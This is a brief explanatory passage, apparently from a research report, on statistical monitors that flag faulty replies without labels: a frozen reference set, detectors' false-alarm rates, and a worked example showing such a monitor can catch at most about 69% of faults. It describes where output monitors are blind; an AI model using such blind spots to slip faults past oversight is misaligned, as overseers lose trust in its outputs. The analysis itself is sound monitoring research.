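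Balachandran's remedy compares each candidate with a frozen set that the stream can't change. The wrong share then never exceeded 11.1% in the main tests. But a frozen set goes out of date. Detectors calibrated once on training data flagged an average of 19.4% of normal items, when their target was 10%.

Without labels, no method can fully avoid the trade-off between limiting false alarms and catching faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are faulty, and another 95 are normal but look exactly like the faulty ones. A harmless change could produce an identical stream in which all 1,000 replies are normal. The monitor can't tell the two cases apart, so to keep false alarms within 10% in the harmless case, it can flag at most 100 replies in either. It also can't distinguish among the 145 suspicious replies, so it will catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the faults on average. Doing better requires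 someone to read and label some of the replies.
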